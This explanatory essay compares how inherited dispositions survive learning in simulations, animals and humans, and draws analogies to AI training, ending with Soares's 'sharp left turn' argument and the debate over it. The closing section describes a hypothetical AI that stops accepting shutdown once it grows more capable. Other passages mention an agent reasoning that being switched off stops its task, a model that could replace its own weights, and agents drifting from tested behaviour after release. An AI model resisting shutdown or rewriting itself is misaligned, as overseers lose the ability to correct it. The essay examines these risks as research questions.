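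After that, fitness differences were so small that chance largely decided which version of a gene took over, a process known as genetic drift. Without selection or mutation, a version that 30% of the population carries has a 30% chance of eventually becoming universal. Harvey ran the simulation 20 times for 500 generations. In 19 runs, at least one position had a learnable gene in every individual. Selection could no longer remove that gene, because no individual had an alternative to pass on. The share of learnable genes at the end ranged from about 6% to 20%, and Harvey could not explain why earlier versions of the simulation had produced higher figures.

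So a trait may stay open to learning because of chance events in its ancestry, even in an environment that never changes. By analogy, if training leaves some part of an AI agent's behaviour easy to change, the developer shouldn't assume the flexibility is useful.

Evolution can also favour fast learning without making the behaviour inborn. In *Evolution imposes an inductive bias that alters and accelerates learning dynamics*, Midler and Vazquez (2026) briefly trained each network in a population on a task and selected parents by their performance afterwards. Children inherited their parents' weights from before this training, with small random changes. One task was to learn which attributes belonged to various plants and animals. Over 4,000 generations, the networks' error on this task before training stayed flat or rose, but a network that started from the evolved weights needed 148 passes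 through the data to reach a set standard, compared with 1,597 for a network without them.

The journal's reviewers called the evidence incomplete, and the tasks were simple. Still, the experiment suggests that two release checkpoints of an AI agent could perform equally badly on a task when first tested, even though one would learn it ten times faster after release. A developer would have to let both learn for a while to see the difference.

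### Agents that inherit an evaluator

Hinton and Nowlan's individuals stop learning when they find the useful pattern, but the program, not anything in their genes, recognises it. Batali and Grundy (1996) point out in *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* that a real animal needs some inborn way of judging whether its actions help or harm it. A system that makes these judgements could itself learn, but only under the guidance of another evaluator, so at least one evaluator must be innate to avoid an infinite regress.

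Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions between Learning and Evolution*, gave simulated agents an evaluator of this kind. Their agents live on a grid with plants to eat, carnivores to avoid, trees that offer shelter, and walls. Each agent inherits two small neural networks. The action network chooses where to move, and learning changes its weights throughout the agent's life. The evaluation network receives the same inputs and outputs a single number rating how good the situation is. Its weights stay fixed until the agent dies.

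Learning depends on the change in that number after each move:

r = E(now) − E(before),

where E is the output of the evaluation network. If r is positive, the agent becomes more likely to repeat the move in similar situations, and if r is negative, less likely. For example, an agent whose evaluator scores nearby plants highly will learn to walk towards food. An agent whose evaluator scores nearby carnivores highly will learn just as efficiently to walk towards them, and will probably die before it has many offspring. In this way evolution selects evaluators without any direct measure of their accuracy.

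Ackley and Littman found that populations with both learning and evolution outlived the others. Their paper left out the learning rates and any statistical tests, so Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo rebuilt their simulated world and ran each type of agent 4,000 times (*Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). Each run ended when the last agent died or after 2,000 steps. They also tested agents that used short lists of adjustable rules instead of neural networks.

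| Type of agent | Mean survival in steps, neural networks | Mean survival in steps, rule lists |
|---|---|---|
| Learning and evolution | 1,075 | 1,277 |
| Learning alone | 1,015 | 1,149 |
| Evolution alone | 837 | 1,013 |
| Fixed random weights | 905 | Not tested |

Agents that moved at random survived for 864 steps, longer than neural agents with evolution alone. Learning and evolution together did best, as in the original, but for neural networks their lead over learning alone was only about 6%. Rule lists with learning alone outlasted neural networks that had both. The limit of 2,000 steps, which Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo set because of their hardware, may favour learning, since evolution needs many generations to have much effect.

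Learning alone succeeded even though those agents inherited nothing and so had no evolved evaluator to learn from. One possible explanation is that in a large enough group, a few agents may start with a helpful evaluator by luck, and a run lasts until its last agent dies.

Ackley and Littman made it fairly easy for an accurate evaluator to evolve, because the evaluation network received the agent's health and energy as inputs. Batali and Grundy gave their agents no such inputs. In one of their worlds, the situation is a row of four binary digits, and each of the four possible actions flips one digit. Two ones raise the agent's fitness, three or four lower it, and fewer than two leave it unchanged. The agent sees the digits but isn't told which features affect its fitness.

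In some of these worlds the agents evolved evaluators that predicted fitness fairly well, and learners outperformed agents with only inborn behaviour. The learners' inborn behaviour also improved over the generations, as Baldwin had predicted. In other worlds this did not happen. The evolved evaluators were also systematically inaccurate about their worlds, often in ways that made good behaviour more likely. This fits the earlier example of the creature that reached more fruit trees when rewarded for each step towards one.

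The Baldwin effect may also weaken an evaluator that once worked well. When young agents have to learn that plants are food, a mutation that makes the evaluator score plants badly is likely to be fatal. Once agents inherit an action network that already makes them approach plants, the same mutation does less harm, at least if learning is too slow to undo the inborn habit. Selection on the evaluator then weakens, and drift can alter the evaluator, much as drift fixed learnable genes in Harvey's simulation. The population would seem healthy until its circumstances changed and its members had to rely on learning again. If AI training works similarly, good behaviour at release would be weak evidence that an agent's later learning has good guidance.

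### Rewards learned across lifetimes

Evolution by mutation finds good evaluators slowly. In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?*, Zheng, Oh and colleagues (2020) instead used gradients, adjusting a reward function step by step in the direction that improved results. Each simulated agent begins life with a random policy (its rule for choosing actions) and learns over hundreds of attempts from rewards produced by a neural network. After every few policy updates, an outer process adjusts the reward network to increase the agent's total task score over its lifetime. Only the reward network passes from one lifetime to the next. The method is a practical way to approximate the optimal reward function of Singh, Lewis and Barto.

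Zheng and colleagues used four tasks, all in small grid worlds:

| Task | What the agent faces | What the learned reward encouraged |
|---|---|---|
| Empty Rooms | An invisible goal that stays in one place for a lifetime of 200 episodes | Visiting new places until the agent found the goal, then returning to it |
| Random ABC | Object B is always bad or worthless, while the values of A and C vary between lifetimes | Avoiding B, trying A and C once each, then choosing the better one |
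| Key-Box | The same choice, but the objects are boxes that need a key | Fetching the key first, although the key itself earns nothing |
| Non-stationary ABC | A and C exchange values every 250 episodes | Becoming less committed to the best object shortly before the exchange |

In Key-Box, agents that learned directly from the task's own score never learned to open a box, while agents that learned from the learned reward came close to the best possible exploration. The reward network worked this well because it took in the agent's whole history, including earlier episodes, and it did much worse when the researchers gave it only the current step. This made it more flexible than Ackley and Littman's evaluator, which reacted only to the present situation. Curiosity, caution and readiness for change all emerged because they helped agents score higher over a lifetime.

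The researchers then compared this inherited reward with two methods that pass on policies. One, MAML, finds starting weights that a learner can adapt to a new task in a few updates. The other, RL², trains a network to use its internal memory to adapt as it acts. In an unchanged world, agents from both methods started ahead because they could already move around and reach objects. RL² agents did better overall than agents with the inherited reward, though the latter eventually reached about the same level.

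The ranking changed in one test on Random ABC that swapped the controls for left and right, and for up and down. Agents with the inherited reward learned to use the new controls, while agents with inherited policies did badly. An inherited policy contains a habit such as "press left to reach A", which now leads away from A. The inherited reward still gives the right feedback because it scores the agent's arrival at A, whichever action brought it there.

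The reward also worked for agents with four extra diagonal moves, and for agents that used Q-learning, a different learning method from the one the agents used while the reward was trained. Zheng and colleagues could not test the inherited policies in either case, because a policy trained for four actions has no output for the new ones, and a policy comes with its own way of learning.

An inherited habit affects behaviour until learning replaces it, but an inherited fixed reward keeps influencing what the agent learns, and can rebuild a behaviour after a change has made the old habit useless. If AI agents resemble these simulated learners, a disposition that works through evaluation should survive new tools or a new training method better than one that consists only of habits. Some researchers propose fixed evaluators for AI agents for related reasons.

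However, a bad evaluator would persist for the same reason as a good one. The experiments changed how agents could act and learn, but not the aims of the task. If B became valuable in a new world, an inherited reward that punished the agent whenever it approached B could keep it from learning that B was now valuable.

### What the simulations assume

In all of these simulations, the programmer decides what counts as success. Hinton and Nowlan wrote down a formula for fitness, and Zheng and colleagues specified the score the reward network had to increase. An AI developer who wants an agent to be honest and helpful has no such formula. The simulations can show how well an inherited evaluator serves a known aim, but they don't address how to choose a measure that captures what people want.

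The simulated worlds are also small, and some results depend on carefully chosen numbers. Hinton and Nowlan gave their individuals 1,000 trials, close to the 1,024 settings that ten switches allow. When Belew raised the initial share of wrong genes from 25% to 31%, the population took much longer to start improving. When Harvey reduced the highest possible fitness from 20 to 2, successful individuals typically spread rapidly around generation 50 instead of between generations 5 and 15. Such simulations show that a process can happen and help explain why, but they are poor evidence of how often or how fast it happens in animals or AI agents.

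Ackley and Littman's agents are also simpler than a language model in that they respond to changes in a number without any idea of where it comes from. They may stumble on situations that their evaluator scores too highly and learn to return to them, but they cannot form a theory of the evaluator or plan around it. A language model has read about reward functions and can reason about how its developer might score its work. The simulated agents also cannot alter their evaluators, because the programmers gave them no action that would do so, whereas the model that Fan and colleagues tested could replace its own weights.

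## Experiments on what animals learn easily and what they resist learning

Researchers can look up what a simulated learner inherited, but with living animals they have to work this out from behaviour, for example by teaching the same lesson with different cues and comparing the results. Experiments since the 1960s have shown that animals learn some associations much faster than others, which biologists call prepared learning. In the 1950s many psychologists had expected the choice of cue to matter little, because they thought the same laws of learning held for every species, signal and reward. Researchers have also bred animals for what they learn, and followed learned behaviour for long enough to see whether it lasts.

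### Taste with illness, light and sound with shock

The best-known example of prepared learning came from radiation research. According to *The Garcia-Koelling Selective Association Effect* (Domjan, 2015), the psychologist John Garcia was giving rats low doses of radiation and found that they drank less from the plastic bottles in the radiation chamber than from the glass bottles in their home cages. Garcia suspected that the plastic changed the taste of the water. When the researchers flavoured the chamber's water with saccharin, the rats drank much less.

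Garcia and Koelling (1966), in *Relation of cue to consequence in avoidance learning*, compared taste with light and sound as cues. Rats drank saccharin-flavoured water from a spout, and their licking set off a light and a noise. The researchers then made some of the rats ill, with radiation or an injection of lithium, and gave others a shock to the feet. After several rounds, they tested the taste separately from the light and noise. The rats that had been ill avoided the taste much more than the light and noise, while the shocked rats did the opposite.

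This reversal shows that the rats more readily connected each consequence with one kind of cue. If they had just noticed tastes more than lights, both groups would have avoided the taste more. If illness were just a stronger punishment than shock, the ill rats would have had the stronger aversion to both cues. Psychologists call this selective learning the Garcia effect, and it makes sense outside the laboratory, where food often causes sickness and a sight or sound often comes before an injury.

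However, the original experiment had no control groups. In 1976 the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Peter Holland suggested that illness might make rats wary of tastes for a while, and shock might make them wary of lights and noises, without the rats learning any connection between the two. Domjan and Van Miller found that such wariness exists but soon fades. Rats avoided an unfamiliar light or noise immediately after a shock, but not five minutes later. They avoided an unfamiliar taste 35 minutes after receiving lithium, but not six hours after.

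Miller and Domjan then ran an experiment in which temporary wariness could not explain the result. They gave each rat one cue, either a flash of light or the taste of saccharin, followed by either a shock or lithium to make it ill. The next day they gave it the other, so every trained rat had experienced both shock and illness. In a test four days later, rats almost completely avoided a light that had been followed by shock or a taste that had been followed by illness. They showed no sign of having learned from a taste followed by shock or a light followed by illness.

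Another objection was that adult rats might have learned from experience that sickness follows food. Domjan and colleagues therefore tested pups, using the feel of a cardboard floor instead of light and sound because very young rats cannot yet see or hear. Both five-day-old and one-day-old pups connected taste with illness and the floor with shock, which makes learning after birth an unlikely explanation.

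Adult rats can learn to avoid a taste even if the illness follows hours later. One-day-old pups learned to do so only if the injection came immediately, and a 30-minute delay prevented it. The two parts of the Garcia effect therefore developed separately, with the readiness to connect taste with illness present on the first day and the ability to connect them across a long gap appearing later.

The effect is a difference in how easily rats learn, since under other conditions they can learn to avoid a taste paired with shock. There is also less evidence for it than the experiment's fame suggests. Domjan estimates that, of about 3,000 reports on taste aversion, fewer than a dozen used the full comparison of two cues and two consequences.

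### Fear of snakes but not of flowers

In 1971 the psychologist Martin Seligman applied a similar idea to human fears. Many people have phobias of snakes, spiders or heights, but few have phobias of hammers or electrical outlets, which may be just as likely to hurt them. Under Seligman's preparedness theory, people quickly learn to fear things that threatened their distant ancestors. In later experiments, Arne Öhman and colleagues showed volunteers pictures followed by electric shocks. After the shocks stopped, the volunteers' skin response faded more slowly for pictures of snakes and spiders than for pictures of flowers and mushrooms.

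Some researchers failed to reproduce the result, and critics also questioned what it means. The skin response may show that a picture caught someone's attention rather than frightened them. Every adult volunteer had also already heard stories about snakes, so the difference could come from culture.

Cook and Mineka (1989), in *Observational Conditioning of Fear to Fear-Relevant Versus Fear-Irrelevant Stimuli in Rhesus Monkeys*, avoided the problem of culture by using 22 laboratory-raised monkeys that had never seen a snake or a flower. The monkeys learned from films of other monkeys reacting in terror. The researchers had filmed these reactions to a live snake and a very large toy one, then replaced the snake in the picture with either a smaller toy snake or silk flowers, so both versions showed exactly the same fear.

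Each monkey watched one version over 12 sessions. Before and after, the researchers put food behind an open box containing a toy snake or silk flowers, and timed how long the monkey took to reach over the box. At first all the monkeys reached quickly. After the films, those that had seen fear of snakes hesitated much longer and showed more signs of fear, such as grimacing or retreating to the back of the cage. Those that had seen fear of flowers still reached quickly.

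In a second experiment, 20 other monkeys watched films with a toy crocodile and a toy rabbit. Monkeys learned to fear the crocodile when the films showed fear of it, but did not learn to fear the rabbit when the films showed fear of the rabbit. Each film also showed a calm reaction to the other toy, which helps test whether seeing a frightened monkey simply makes observers nervous about reptiles. In a similar earlier experiment with snakes and flowers, only 2 of the 13 monkeys that saw fear of flowers and calm near snakes showed signs of becoming afraid of snakes.

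When Cook and Mineka used toy snakes and flowers as signals for a reward, monkeys learned about both at similar rates. So when monkeys resisted connecting flowers with fear, it was not because the flowers were too dull to learn about.

The monkeys did not inherit the fear itself. Monkeys raised in the wild are usually afraid of snakes, but those raised in the laboratory usually reach over a snake without hesitating until they have seen another monkey's terror. As with the networks that Midler and Vazquez evolved, testing the monkeys before any learning would not have revealed the difference.

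The researchers used only a few toys, so the experiments do not show which feature the monkeys respond to. The experiments also cannot show that snakes killed enough of the monkeys' ancestors to produce this readiness to learn.

### Bats, flies and wasps

Comparisons between species suggest that animals learn most easily about whatever helps them find food. *“Prepared learning” in bats* (2016), a biologist's blog post, describes experiments with *Glossophaga soricina*, a flower-feeding bat that can learn the location of food in one trial. This is useful because flowers stay in place. But when researchers rewarded the bat for choosing one of two shapes and kept swapping the shapes' positions, it needed more than 5,000 trials to reach 85% correct. It could not ignore which side each shape was on, and it lost what it had learned about the shapes when the researchers moved it to another room.

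A Natterer's bat, which eats insects, learned about shape after accidentally sliding into a round bowl of mealworms just once. It then attacked that bowl repeatedly, even after the researcher had moved or emptied it. Given a choice between the empty round bowl and a square one holding about 250 live mealworms, it struck the round bowl 20 times and the square one twice. Four more bats of the species later learned to find food by shape, and this learning seemed to interfere with their use of location.

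The flower bats also showed that learning can override an inherited disposition. They are attracted to a sulphur compound in flower scent the first time they smell it. But when the researcher moved a feeder a short distance after the bats had learned its location, they hovered at the empty spot on the wall before going to the scented feeder. Their inherited tendency to rely on location temporarily outweighed their inherited attraction to the scent.

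These bats differ in much more than diet, and nobody watched the differences evolve. Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens, however, observed prepared learning evolving in fruit flies. Their flies chose between two places to lay eggs, which differed in colour and smell. One contained quinine, a bitter substance, and eggs laid in the place paired with quinine did not survive. Before laying its eggs, a fly could learn which colour or smell to avoid.

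The researchers varied how well each cue predicted quinine. In one environment colour was a perfect predictor and smell was much less reliable, and in another the reverse was true. In a third both cues were reliable, and in a fourth both were unreliable. Dunlap-Lehtilä reported that after 40 generations, flies from environments with reliable smells learned better about smell than about colour, and flies from environments with reliable colours did the opposite. The rule comparing reliability with certainty predicts this result. According to the blog post, flies from the environment where only smell was reliable also became less sensitive to the link between colour and quinine.

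The experiment shows that selection can produce prepared learning quickly when one cue is consistently better than another. This makes it more plausible that the Garcia effect and monkeys' fear of snakes arose in the same way, though it does not prove that they did.

Selection can also improve learning more generally. Kraaijeveld, Oostra and colleagues (2018), in *Regulatory and sequence evolution in response to selection for improved associative learning*, describe an experiment with parasitic wasps, which lay their eggs in the pupae of other insects. Each female found pupae on a yellow or a blue background. A day later, the researchers put her in a tube with one yellow end and one blue end. In four selected lines, they bred only from females that went to the colour where they had found pupae. In four control lines, they picked the mothers at random.

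Within ten generations the selected lines had become better at learning colours, while the control lines showed no consistent change. The selected wasps were also better at learning about other cues and rewards. Kraaijeveld and colleagues found that the selected and control lines differed consistently at 118 positions in 51 regions of the genome, and in the activity of 36 gene transcripts. Many of these genome differences probably spread only because they lay close to useful ones, but the pattern suggests that several genes were involved.

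One possible reason the flies became specialised and the wasps did not is that flies lost their eggs if they relied on a misleading cue, while nothing in the wasp experiment penalised fast learning about other cues. If AI training works similarly, rewarding an agent for learning quickly on one kind of task could also make it quicker to learn other things, including habits its developer does not want. To get a more selective learner, the developer would have to include misleading cues in training and penalise the agent for learning from them.

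### Early learning that closes

Some inherited dispositions affect when an animal learns as well as what it learns. Soon after hatching, a chick becomes attached to the first conspicuous object it sees and follows it, a process called imprinting. In nature this is usually the mother hen, but in a laboratory it can be an artificial object.

*Origins of Knowledge* (Versace and Vallortigara, 2015) reviews experiments with newly hatched chicks that had never seen a face or a moving animal. The chicks preferred a face-like pattern, with two spots above a third, to other arrangements. They preferred dots of light that moved like the joints of a walking animal to dots that moved like the same animal rotating stiffly. They also preferred an object that moved by itself to one that moved only after another object struck it.

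One theory explains these results with two systems. The first directs the chick towards anything with the general features of a caregiver, and the second learns what the chick's own caregiver looks like. The first system is one of the crude inborn detectors that could answer part of Turner's argument.

It is hard to be sure that a preference present at hatching is unlearned. Ducklings prefer the calls of their own species, but Versace and Vallortigara cite work showing that this preference depends partly on the ducklings hearing their own calls inside the egg. The visual experiments are easier to control because researchers can hatch chicks in the dark and decide what they see first.

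Chicks imprint most readily during a short sensitive period after hatching, and once a chick has formed an attachment, a new object has much less effect. The timing of song learning is well documented in the zebra finch, a songbird whose males learn by copying adults. According to *Statistical learning in songbirds*, a young male starts to babble about 30 days after hatching and sings roughly a million syllables while practising. At about 100 days, his song becomes fixed for life.

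Lotem and Halpern treat the length of a sensitive period as something evolution can adjust, like the speed at which memories fade. A short period protects what an animal learned early from later interference, but it also preserves early mistakes. A finch that hears no adult male during its sensitive period develops an abnormal song and keeps singing it as an adult. Similarly, fixing an AI agent's weights after release protects what it learned in training but also preserves any mistakes it learned there.

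### Trained animals that slid back

Keller and Marian Breland trained animals for advertisements, fairs and tourist attractions. They used methods they had learned as students of the psychologist B. F. Skinner, in which the trainer rewards an action with food until the animal performs it reliably. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961) describes what went wrong with some of them.

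They taught pigs to carry large wooden coins to a piggy bank, with food after every four or five coins. At first a pig did this quickly and neatly, but over weeks or months it began to drop each coin on the way, push it along the ground with its snout, toss it in the air and drop it again. Eventually the pig took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and no longer earned enough food for the day. One pig after another developed this behaviour, and making them hungrier only strengthened it.

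A raccoon learned to pick up one coin and drop it into a metal box, although it was reluctant to let go. When the Brelands required two coins for each reward, the raccoon spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them into the box, much as raccoons handle crayfish. The rubbing got worse even though it delayed the reward.

Other problems began only when an object moved. Chickens learned to peck plastic capsules off a slide so that customers could take them. Once the capsules started rolling towards them, about 20% of the chickens began dragging them into the cage and pounding them on the floor, as a bird might do with a seed pod or an insect. Other chickens had learned to swing a toy bat at a ball from inside a cage. When the Brelands removed the cage to take photographs, the chickens chased the ball all over the field, although they had never been able to reach it before and got no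 reward for chasing it.

The Brelands called this instinctive drift, meaning that an animal's behaviour gradually moves from the trained response towards a strong instinctive behaviour close to it, even if this delays or prevents the reward. The food may contribute to the drift. If a coin regularly leads to food, a pig may start treating the coin as food, and each further reward would strengthen the link between the two.

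The Brelands chose these case reports from their own experience. They don't say how many pigs they trained, and they had no comparison group that worked for something other than food. Domjan points out that no study of this kind before Garcia and Koelling's convincingly compared several cues with several consequences. The Brelands also had many successes. About 80% of the chickens never failed the capsule task, so instinctive drift is a risk in particular situations rather than a general law.

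The timing still matters for anyone who tests a trained behaviour. A customer who watched a pig in its first week would have seen it perform reliably. By analogy, an AI agent could pass its tests before release and later return to older habits if its daily tasks keep triggering them. The pig experiments cannot show how often this happens in AI agents.

### The return of the zebra finch song

An inherited pattern can also return over several generations of learners. In *De novo establishment of wild-type song culture in the zebra finch*, Fehér, Wang and colleagues (2009) began with male zebra finches that had grown up without hearing an adult male sing. Compared with wild-type song, the song of normal colonies, theirs had an irregular rhythm and long, monotonous or stuttering syllables.

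The researchers kept each of 13 unrelated young males in a soundproof chamber with one of these isolated birds as its tutor. The pupils copied their tutors' syllables but corrected some oddities. They accurately reproduced the length of syllables up to about 230 milliseconds long but shortened longer ones. One pupil cut a 367-millisecond syllable to 243 milliseconds. If a single syllable dominated the tutor's song, the pupils reduced its share to between 20% and 30%, which is within the normal range.

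Some of these pupils then tutored other young birds, and the researchers continued some of the chains for up to five generations. They combined many measurements into one score for each aspect of the song. In the table, lower scores mean the song is closer to wild-type song.

| Aspect of song | Isolated tutors and other isolated birds | First pupils | Later pupils | Wild-type birds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
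| Sound within syllables | 1.3 | 0.3 | 0.03 | −0.4 |
| How long a sound stays the same | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.02 | −0.3 |
| Rhythm | 4.1 | 2.2 | 1.4 | −2 |

On the measures in the first two rows, the first pupils covered more than half the distance to wild-type song, and later pupils covered about three quarters. In rhythm, even later pupils covered less than half. The evidence for the first pupils' change is stronger than the evidence for further change in later generations, because those generations included only eight birds, which differed significantly from the first pupils on just one measure, how long a sound stays the same.

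Fehér and colleagues explain the return with a simple model. Leaving out variation between individuals, it says

Pₙ₊₁ = g + cPₙ,

where Pₙ is the song score in generation n, c is the share of a tutor's score that a pupil takes on, and g is what the pupil contributes whatever its tutor sings. If c is 1, copying errors accumulate without limit. If c is between 0 and 1, the song settles at g/(1 − c), wherever it started. The researchers estimated c at 0.86 for the sound within syllables. At that rate, a deviation from the final song would take about five generations to halve. The averages in the table moved faster, so the estimate, based on 13 pupils, is probably rough.

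The researchers also started a small colony with one isolated male and three females. Over a few generations, the colony's song moved towards the wild type in much the same way, despite competition for mates and contact with siblings. They had only one colony, so they could judge this result only by eye.

The birds inherited a bias in how they copied songs, and its effects accumulated as each new generation applied it again. They did not inherit a complete wild-type song, because the isolated males would then have sung it. This resembles the chains of learners that return to their shared prior, although the finch experiment does not show that the birds follow Bayes' rule.

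Such a bias can restore what is typical of a species, but not necessarily a local tradition. *Rescue of the traditional song culture of a critically endangered songbird* describes an effort to teach zoo-bred regent honeyeaters, an Australian species, the typical song of the Blue Mountains. At the start, only two males in the zoo population, both from the wild, sang it. None of the young birds learned it in the first year of tutoring. The researchers then adjusted their methods, and by the end of the experiment 32 males sang it, or 42% of the males in the zoo population. The comparison suggests that an AI agent might recover a behaviour supported by a general bias after a disturbance, but might need to see particular examples again to recover a behaviour that depends on them.

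### A hypothesis about what persists

The dispositions in these experiments seem to share some features. Many respond to a simple trigger, such as a taste or a pattern of spots. Some depend on a source of reward or punishment that learning does not easily change, such as food or illness. Some appear early in life, and some come back whenever the animal meets the trigger or a new learner starts. These features may help a disposition survive later learning.

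| Disposition | Trigger | Fixed reward or punishment | Present early | What brings it back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rats connect taste with illness | A taste | Illness | Yes, at one day old | Becoming ill after eating or drinking |
| Monkeys readily learn to fear snakes | A snake-like object | Unclear, though the sight of another monkey's fear disturbs them | Unknown, since the monkeys tested were at least four years old | Unknown |
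| Chicks approach face-like patterns | Three spots | None identified | Yes, at hatching | Seeing the pattern while young |
| Pigs root with coins | An object that leads to food | Food | Unknown | Each new trial |
| Finches correct abnormal songs | Syllables that are too long or too frequent | None identified | Yes, while learning to sing | Each new pupil |

The simple trigger is the only feature that appears in every row, perhaps because of how researchers work. A toy snake or a card with three spots is easy to present in a laboratory, while a disposition that responds to something complicated, such as betrayal, would be much harder to test. The experiments are also famous because the dispositions persisted, and the thousands of animals that the Brelands trained without trouble get far less attention.

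The flower bats are a counterexample because they went to a learned location first, even though their attraction to the scent has a simple trigger, leads to food and needs no earlier experience. They then visited the scented feeder, so learning had made the attraction secondary without removing it. People can also act against drives such as hunger, which seem to have most of the same features.

None of the experiments changed one feature while keeping the others the same, so they cannot show which features matter. Researchers could test this with a selection experiment, breeding some lines of flies to be attracted to a simple cue and others to be equally attracted to a combination of cues. They could then punish the flies for approaching those cues and count how many trials each attraction takes to disappear. AI developers can run the equivalent test faster by training copies of one model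 to have different dispositions and then giving them all the same later training.

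## The human record and the dispute over what it implies for AI

Humans learn more from one another than other animals do, so human history is the longest record of how extensive learning after birth affects inherited dispositions. People still seek food, sex and status and care for children. But culture has changed how they satisfy these drives, and in many countries they now have far fewer children than they could raise. Some AI researchers see this as a warning about agents that grow more capable as they learn. Others think it has almost no bearing on AI.

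### Old drives in new surroundings

Newborns already prefer sweet tastes. For most of human history, sweetness meant ripe fruit or honey, which were scarce enough that a strong liking for them did little harm. Sugar and fat are now cheap all year, and the World Health Organization estimates that about one person in eight was living with obesity in 2022. Artificial sweeteners satisfy the drive with almost none of the energy that made it useful. The liking for sugar fits the hypothesis about what persists, since it has a simple trigger, appears early and brings a reward at every meal.

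Learning can reverse an inborn response, though often only for particular things. Babies reject bitter tastes, but many adults learn to enjoy coffee. Those adults will probably still spit out a bitter nut.

Contraception separates sex from reproduction, much as a sweetener separates taste from energy. According to the United Nations, the world average fell from 3.3 births per woman in 1990 to about 2.3 in 2024. In more than half of countries, the average is now below 2.1, roughly the level that keeps a population steady. Most people still have children or want them. In a 2022 survey of Michigan adults by the psychologists Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal, about 22% neither had children nor wanted any.

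Parents also limited their families long before modern contraception. Bugos and McCarthy (1984) recorded 141 births among the Ayoreo, a foraging people in Bolivia, and 54 of them ended in infanticide. Foragers, who have to carry small children from camp to camp, tend to want fewer children than farmers do, whose children can work. So people may have inherited a readiness to adjust family size to circumstances rather than an urge to have as many children as possible.

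In 1891 the anthropologist Edward Westermarck proposed that children who grow up together later feel little sexual interest in one another. This tendency would usually prevent inbreeding, because childhood companions are usually siblings. On many of Israel's collective farming communities, or kibbutzim, unrelated children of the same age lived together in a children's house from infancy. The sociologist Joseph Shepher reported in 1971 that of 2,769 marriages among people raised this way, only 14 were between members of the same peer group. None of those couples had spent all of their first six years together.

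Marriage records can't show why kibbutz peers didn't marry each other. A peer group contained only a few possible partners, and military service introduced young people to many others. When Eran Shor and Dalit Simchai interviewed 60 people raised on kibbutzim for a 2009 study, most described indifference or attraction to their peers, not aversion. In 2012, Debra Lieberman and Thalma Lobel found that people who had lived with their peers for longer felt more aversion to sex with them, which suggests that the aversion is a matter of degree.

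In Taiwan, by contrast, some families adopted a baby girl and later married her to their son. The anthropologist Arthur Wolf found that these couples had fewer children and more divorces than couples who met as adults. The low standing of such marriages may explain part of the difference. If an inherited sexual aversion between people raised together explains the rest, custom determined whom people married without removing that aversion.

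### Customs that lower fitness

A custom can spread even when the people who follow it have fewer children. Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson explained how in *Culture and the Evolutionary Process* (1985), which treats genes and culture as two systems of inheritance. Genes pass only from parents to children, but people also copy teachers, leaders and friends. Such a custom can therefore spread if following it makes someone more likely to become a person whom others copy.

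A simplified version of their argument shows how strong the effect has to be. Suppose that a few families in a society have two children each while everyone else has three. If all children copied their parents, the share of people with the small-family custom would fall by about a third in each generation. Now suppose that a fraction *a* of children copy a prominent adult instead, and that people with the custom are *w* times as likely as others to become prominent, perhaps because they have more time for education. While the custom is rare, its share changes in each generation by a factor of

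(1 − a) × 2/3 + a × w.

If a quarter of children copy prominent adults, the custom spreads whenever *w* is above 2. When *w* is 3, the custom initially grows by 25% a generation, then settles at 37.5% of the population, where the influence of prominent adults balances the effect of smaller families.

People can copy this custom because evolution gave them a readiness to learn from successful others. That readiness is useful on the whole, since without it they would have to discover farming and medicine for themselves. A commenter on *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, an online essay, describes culture as a new layer of replicators that evolves much faster than genes and works on reward circuits that have changed little. Advertising for sweets, for example, teaches people where to satisfy their liking for sugar without changing the liking itself.

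### The argument from evolution to AI

Nate Soares, in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), used this history to predict what may happen to advanced AI. Soares is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of catastrophic risks from AI. Inclusive genetic fitness, the measure at the centre of the argument, is an organism's success in passing on its genes, both through its own offspring and by helping relatives who carry copies. The argument has five steps:

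1. Natural selection optimised human ancestors for fitness.
2. Humans came to pursue other things, such as good food and sex with contraception.
3. The gap between these pursuits and fitness widened as learning and culture grew.
4. Training an AI resembles natural selection in the ways that matter.
5. An AI that does what its developer intends during training may therefore stop doing so as it learns more.

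Soares expects a "sharp left turn", when an AI begins to work well in areas far from its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but its good behaviour does not carry over. He compares this to human evolution. Early humans ate because they were hungry and could not have reasoned about genetic fitness. Modern humans can reason about it, but they still don't choose food to maximise the number of copies of their genes. The turn does not require an AI to redesign itself, since humans surpassed other animals without being able to rewire their own brains.

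The argument also holds that many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to think accurately, because false beliefs cause failures whatever the goal. An agent that misjudges how much weight a bridge can bear will fail whether it is trying to build the bridge or sabotage it. Soares compares good thinking to a well that many kinds of training slide into. The AI's goals can still vary, and nothing equally strong pulls them towards what the developer wants. Better thinking can also weaken restraints learned earlier. For example, an agent trained to accept shutdown may work out that it cannot finish its task if it is switched off.

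To show how a developer could miss the problem, Soares imagines a company that trains systems in video games and simulations. The systems follow instructions in English, let designated characters remove them from a game, and answer moral questions well. The staff conclude that alignment is easy. After the turn, the systems still judge situations accurately but are no longer willing to accept shutdown. Soares therefore regards good answers to moral questions as weak evidence either way.

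### Fitness as a target or a measure

Some critics reject the argument's first step, that natural selection selected for fitness. They say selection favours particular traits in particular places, and fitness only measures how strongly it favours them. If a breeder who likes pale moths breeds all of them but only half of the dark ones, pale moths have twice the fitness of dark moths, but it would be strange to say that the breeder was selecting for fitness. Similarly, pale moths did best in clean English woodland, and dark ones did best when soot blackened the trees. On this view, we would expect people to care about what selection favoured, including children, food and friends, and they do. Because selection kept changing what it favoured, an AI trained steadily towards one aim might keep that aim even better than people kept theirs.

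Defenders of the argument answer that the breeder's preference causes the difference in fitness, whereas in the woodland a difference in survival causes the change in colour. Reproductive success is therefore the constant in nature, however often the useful colour changes. Training can also favour different behaviour at different times. A program that learns the board game Go by playing against copies of itself may pick up a tactic that beats weak opponents, then lose it once its opponents improve.

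The dispute matters less for a modest version of the argument than for a strong one. The modest version is only that a disposition that produces a result in one environment may not produce it in another. Sweeteners and contraception support this whether fitness was a target or a measure. The strong version is that behaviour will end up unrecognisably far from the original aim. The persistence of parental love is evidence against this.

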